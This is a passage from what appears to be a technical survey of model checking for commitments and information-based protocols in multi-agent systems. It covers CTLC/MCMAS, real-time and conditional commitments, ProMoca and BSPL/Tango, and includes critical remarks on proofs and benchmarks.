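Binary decision diagrams keep memory use low, but running time grows quickly. Each additional pair of agents multiplies the number of states by almost nine.

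Bentahar and colleagues tested the later version on car insurance claims, with a policyholder, an insurer, a call center, a repairer and two other agents. This time they checked that promises are kept, and no run violated the commitments they tested, such as the repairer's commitment to repair the car. When they changed the model so that the policyholder could fail to pay, MCMAS found a counterexample.

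The largest model had 48 agents and 6.9 trillion states, and checking it took about four hours. Six agents gave 41 states and twelve gave 1,669, just under 41 × 41, so the added agents mostly handle a second claim that hardly affects the first. Checking a single claim would therefore have revealed almost as much.

### Conditions, deadlines and trust

Most promises depend on a condition, which the first versions of CTLC could not express directly. *Formal Specification and Automatic Verification of Multi-Agent Conditional Commitments and their Applications* (El Kholy, 2016) distinguishes weak conditional commitments, which can hold even if their condition will never be satisfied, from strong ones, which require that the condition be possible to satisfy. The thesis also adds operators for cancelling, releasing, delegating and assigning a commitment, and an extended checker called MCMAS+. The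 complexity of checking remains the same as for CTL.

In *Model Checking Real-Time Conditional Commitment Logic using Transformation*, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2017) add deadlines to commitments, counting each step of the model as one unit of time. In one example, the software controlling an aircraft's landing gear has a commitment to the pilot to retract the gear and close the doors within 15 time units once the handle is up and stays up.

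Strong commitments solve part of the problem with promises written as implications. If nobody can ever join A's loyalty club, A has no strong commitment to deliver to club members. But "if the light is on, the light will be on" is still a strong commitment whenever the light could be on in an accessible state, even though Singh does not count it as a promise.

The logics also differ on when a commitment ends. In the 2012 version, a commitment is still in force when the debtor fulfils it, but in the real-time version it must no longer hold at that point.

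El Menshawy and colleagues translate the model and the formula for NuSMV, which can already check deadlines, instead of extending MCMAS again. The translation labels accessible states and adds a step back from each of them, so that NuSMV can trace a fulfilment back to the state in which the commitment was made. They give a proof that the translated formula is true of the translated model exactly when the original formula is true of the original.

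As published, the translation seems to have a flaw that affects liveness. The steps it adds are ordinary steps of the new model, so they create runs that the original model did not have. Suppose a merchant makes a promise in state 1, passes through state 2, which is accessible from state 1, and always delivers in state 3. In the original model, AF delivered is true in state 1. In the translated model it is false, because a run can alternate between states 1 and 2 forever. The proof treats formulas without commitments as unchanged, even though the translation changes the model in which they are evaluated.

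The experiments would not have exposed this error, because both formulas they tested express only that something is possible. The largest model had 66 agents and 2.4 quadrillion states, and the average total time was 117 milliseconds. The exact number of states is 5²², the same as for 22 separate copies of a five-state ordering protocol. The timing is therefore weak evidence of how fast the method would be on systems whose agents depend on one another.

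The latest extension, *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), combines a trust operator with operators for commitments and their fulfilment, so one formula can refer to both trust and commitments. Its algorithms again extend MCMAS, and the complexity is still that of CTL. A formula for when one agent trusts another to keep a promise would be useful, but it can be no more meaningful than the commitment operator it contains.

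### How likely is an agent to keep its promises?

Even an honest merchant cannot guarantee delivery when relying on a courier. *PROMOCA* (Günay, Liu and Zhang, 2016) therefore presents ProMoca, a modelling language and checker for finding how likely an agent is to keep its commitments, given its beliefs about other agents. The user describes the agent's goals and behaviour, its beliefs about how other agents behave, and the commitments among them. Both behaviour and beliefs can include choices with or without assigned probabilities.

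ProMoca gives each commitment a variable that records its stage in the life cycle, such as active, fulfilled or violated. It updates most of these stages automatically from the commitment's condition, result and deadline, so a commitment begins when the debtor makes it. This is much closer to an ordinary promise than the relation in CTLC, where a commitment can begin because two states happen to look alike.

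An agent complies if every commitment for which it is the debtor satisfies

P≥θ(G(active → F(fulfilled ∨ released))),

which means that, with probability at least θ, the agent fulfils the commitment or is released from it if it ever becomes active. A weaker version also accepts compensation.

ProMoca combines the model with an automaton for the formula and calculates the lowest probability of satisfying the formula across all ways of resolving the open choices. Suppose a manufacturer can service an engine only when a supplier delivers parts on time, and believes this happens with probability 0.9. The manufacturer complies if the required probability θ is 0.8, but not if it is 0.95.

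The threshold applies to each commitment separately. A manufacturer that keeps each of its twelve monthly commitments with probability 0.9 complies for θ = 0.8. But if the months are independent, the probability that it keeps all twelve is only about 28 percent.

ProMoca checks goals in the same way. A goal that the agent wants to achieve repeatedly has the form P≥θ(GF achieved). Günay and colleagues give the example of a merchant who wants to receive payments and believes that a customer buys something every day with probability 0.5. If there is a new 50 percent chance each day, payments arrive infinitely often with probability 1, so the formula is true for any θ. Günay and colleagues, however, say that the goal succeeds for θ = 0.25 and fails for θ = 0.75. GF does not specify how often payments must arrive, so a merchant who cares about daily income needs a formula with a deadline.

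Günay and colleagues compared ProMoca with PRISM, a general-purpose probabilistic model checker, on compliance checks. They stopped any check that took longer than 1,200 seconds.

| Example | Size | ProMoca | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBill | 10 customers at once | 0.31 s | 32.23 s |
| Insurance claims | 100 claims, one after another | 0.087 s | 11.384 s |
| Engine servicing, parts always in stock | 9 months | 9.81 s | 175.81 s |
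| Engine servicing, parts always in stock | 12 months | 242.37 s | stopped |
| Engine servicing with suppliers | 7 months | 17.01 s | 591.36 s |
| Engine servicing with suppliers | 9 months | 365.82 s | stopped |

ProMoca is faster mainly because it applies partial-order reduction to independent commitments. This works very well for ten unrelated customers. In the engine examples, a missed service makes later failures more likely, so the commitments depend on one another and the running time grows exponentially. When suppliers are included, each additional month multiplies the running time by four to five. At that rate, checking a full year would take roughly ten hours.

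The results also depend on probabilities that the modeller supplies, sometimes by intuition. When a check fails, ProMoca gives no counterexample, so the user learns that the agent is too unreliable but not which sequence of events makes it so.

### Protocols defined by information

The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) takes a different approach. It specifies neither promises nor an order of messages, only what information each message needs and what it adds. Singh (2012), in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, gives it a formal meaning and a way to check it. The main example is a purchase with a buyer, a seller and a shipper:

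| Message | From → to | Must already be known to the sender | Set by this message |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | buyer → seller | nothing | ID, item |
| quote | seller → buyer | ID, item | price |
| accept | buyer → seller | ID, item, price | address, response |
| reject | buyer → seller | ID, item, price | outcome, response |
| ship | seller → shipper | ID, item, address | nothing |
| deliver | shipper → buyer | ID, item, address | outcome |

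An agent may send a message only if it knows every value the message needs and does not yet know any value the message sets. The seller can't quote a price before receiving a request, because it doesn't know the item. The agents need no central controller, since each one needs only the messages it has sent and received.

Each ID identifies one enactment, meaning one purchase from start to finish. An enactment is complete when the ID, item, price and outcome all have values. The protocol is safe if no piece of information can be set twice in the same enactment. It is live if the agents can still complete the enactment whatever messages they have sent so far.

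The purchase protocol is both safe and live. It is safe because the outcome could be set twice only if the buyer rejected the offer and the shipper still delivered. The shipper can't deliver without the address, which only "accept" provides, and the buyer can't send both "accept" and "reject" because both set the response.

Small changes break one property or the other:

- **Without "response", the protocol is not safe.** The buyer can now send both messages. "Reject" sets the outcome, and the shipper, who knows nothing of the rejection, sets it again by delivering. It may be odd for a buyer to do this, but the protocol permits it.
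- **Without "ship", the protocol is not live.** A buyer who rejects the offer still completes the enactment. After an acceptance, however, the shipper never learns the address and cannot deliver, and the buyer can no longer reject. The outcome therefore never gets a value.

"Ship" sets no information, so it might look superfluous. Its purpose is to pass on what the shipper needs to know.

An agent can easily avoid conflicts among its own messages because it knows what it has already sent, but conflicts between agents are harder to prevent. In another of Singh's examples, the buyer can cancel an order while the seller sends the goods, and both actions set the outcome. This protocol is unsafe because neither agent can see the other's decision in time. To prevent such a conflict, the protocol must have a single agent make an earlier choice that rules out one of the two actions.

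### Do "safe" and "live" mean the same here?

Safety in BSPL is an invariant, and therefore a safety property in the usual sense. A prefix is bad once two messages have given a value to the same piece of information. This is only one safety property, so a protocol that lets the seller ship to the wrong address can still be safe in BSPL's sense.

Liveness in BSPL means that completion always remains possible, which in CTL is AG EF complete. This resembles the liveness of Petri nets. It is not a liveness property of runs, since the buyer in a live protocol can receive a quote and never answer. Singh accepts this because a protocol cannot require an autonomous agent to send a message.

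The difference is smaller than usual because enactments are finite. Each piece of information can be set only once and the checker counts each message at most once, so the agents eventually run out of messages to send. If completion always remains possible, they cannot run out before the enactment is complete. A live protocol therefore reaches completion if the agents keep sending messages while they can and the network loses none.

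Singh's liveness check relies on the same two assumptions. It translates the protocol into logical clauses, adds the assumptions, and uses a SAT solver to search for an enactment that ends with some required information missing. It also tests whether any enactment can be completed. The safety check searches for an enactment in which two messages set the same information. The purchase protocol needs only 99 clauses for all the checks, and a standard protocol for requesting a service needs 207. These problems are tiny for a SAT solver, but the protocols are also small.

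### Discarding equivalent orders

Agents in BSPL act independently and messages may overtake one another, so even a short protocol has many enactments. Suppose a buyer sends an order, then the seller ships the goods and the buyer pays, either of which can happen first. If the seller ships only after receiving the order, the five events after the buyer sends it can occur in ten different sequences. The differences do not matter, because payment and shipment do not affect each other.

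Singh and Christie's *Tango* presents an algorithm that avoids this repetition. The algorithm builds a tree in which each branch is an enactment and each step sends or receives a message. Before extending a branch, it looks for pairs of possible steps whose order could matter. Two steps conflict in this way if one could prevent the other, or prevent something the other may depend on. The algorithm uses graph coloring to group steps that do not conflict, and needs only one order within each group. In the paper's tests on sample protocols, it produced smaller models than earlier methods and was much faster.

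Tango must keep both orderings in cases such as cancellation. In one of its example protocols, the buyer may cancel until it has paid or received the goods, and the seller may ship until it has received the cancellation. The seller decides the outcome by acknowledging either the cancellation or the payment. This protocol is safe and live by BSPL's definitions.

Suppose, however, that the cancellation and the goods cross in transit. The seller has shipped, so the rules no longer allow it to acknowledge the cancellation. The enactment can still be completed, but only if the buyer pays for an order it tried to cancel, so the seller cannot complete it alone.

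The protocol also allows the buyer to pay at once and the seller to acknowledge the payment without ever shipping. The ID, item, price and outcome then all have values, so the enactment counts as complete. A buyer who wants to be sure of receiving the goods would have to check G(pay → F ship) separately, and the protocol does not satisfy it.
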